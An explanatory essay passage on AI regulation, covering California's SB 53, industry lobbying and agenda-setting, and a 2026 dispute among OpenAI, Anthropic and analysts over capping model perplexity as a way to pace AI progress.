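A voluntary practice can still lead to a stricter public rule. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. Each breach can cost a developer up to $1 million. Legislators could point out that the leading companies already had such frameworks, which made it harder to argue that compliance was impossible. The European code for general-purpose models also built on these frameworks and added deadlines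 and outside testing.

California's SB 53 made companies' voluntary promises enforceable, but it leaves the content of the frameworks mostly to the companies and sets no minimum for what they must promise. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause pledge in February without breaking the law, as long as it explained why.

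Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei has since called for more regulation. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far too slowly to keep up with the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected the proposal to revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In November, Amodei added that evaluators should work inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

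The accusation is plausible, since strict rules can favour incumbents. Amodei answers that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act apply their main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them, and would judge the laws by the burdens smaller companies experience. Even if its motive is partly commercial, a company that asks for a rule binding itself and its rivals is consistent with its complaint about unilateral pledges.

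### How experts thought companies gained influence

For a 2024 study, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers regard as the problem and which solutions they consider). Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the influence of industry money on academics, nine the control of information, and seven officials' deference to prestigious companies.

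These figures show what a small group of informed people noticed, not which channel has the most effect. Agenda-setting may lead the list because it is such a broad category. The interviews also predate some large changes. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026, so AI companies no longer form a single lobby, if they ever did.

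Later investigations have relied more on documents, such as the matching papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments about the code. Agenda-setting seldom produces such documents, because a company that defines the question early may never need to ask for an amendment.

### Companies propose a yardstick for AI progress

A proposal from November 2026 is a public example of agenda-setting. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and he published OpenAI's own figures. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

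Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a sentence. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of this, 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid companies to train a model whose perplexity was below a certain number. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

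On 30 November Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, built a wider proposal on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, can surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

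Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily game it. A cap would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, because loss is measured before that stage.

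Later training could increase a model's abilities without changing its perplexity, much as ventilation holes made the old cigarette test misleading. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this effect from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, if the leading models gained 12 points a year, a cap would still allow a gain of about six. Ivanov doubts that the result applies neatly to the leading companies, which would put far more effort into later training if a cap left them no alternative.

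Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, concluded that such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. They also noted that a company could game the limit by building a very capable model that never used the letter "z". The model would predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within the limit, but would lose almost none of its usefulness.

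OpenAI could still have made the proposal in good faith. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture progress outside initial training and is hard to compare across companies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures to its own disadvantage, and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures. The companies also disagreed in public, which exposed the measure's faults before anyone had written it into a rule.

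But companies also have a stake in which measure the industry adopts. A cap on perplexity would constrain a developer that relies on ever larger initial training runs more than one that is strong in reinforcement learning. A public institute is better placed to choose the measure and run the test, and it could keep the test passages secret to make cheating harder. It would still need each company's permission to test its model and, given Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning, would have to test the finished version too.
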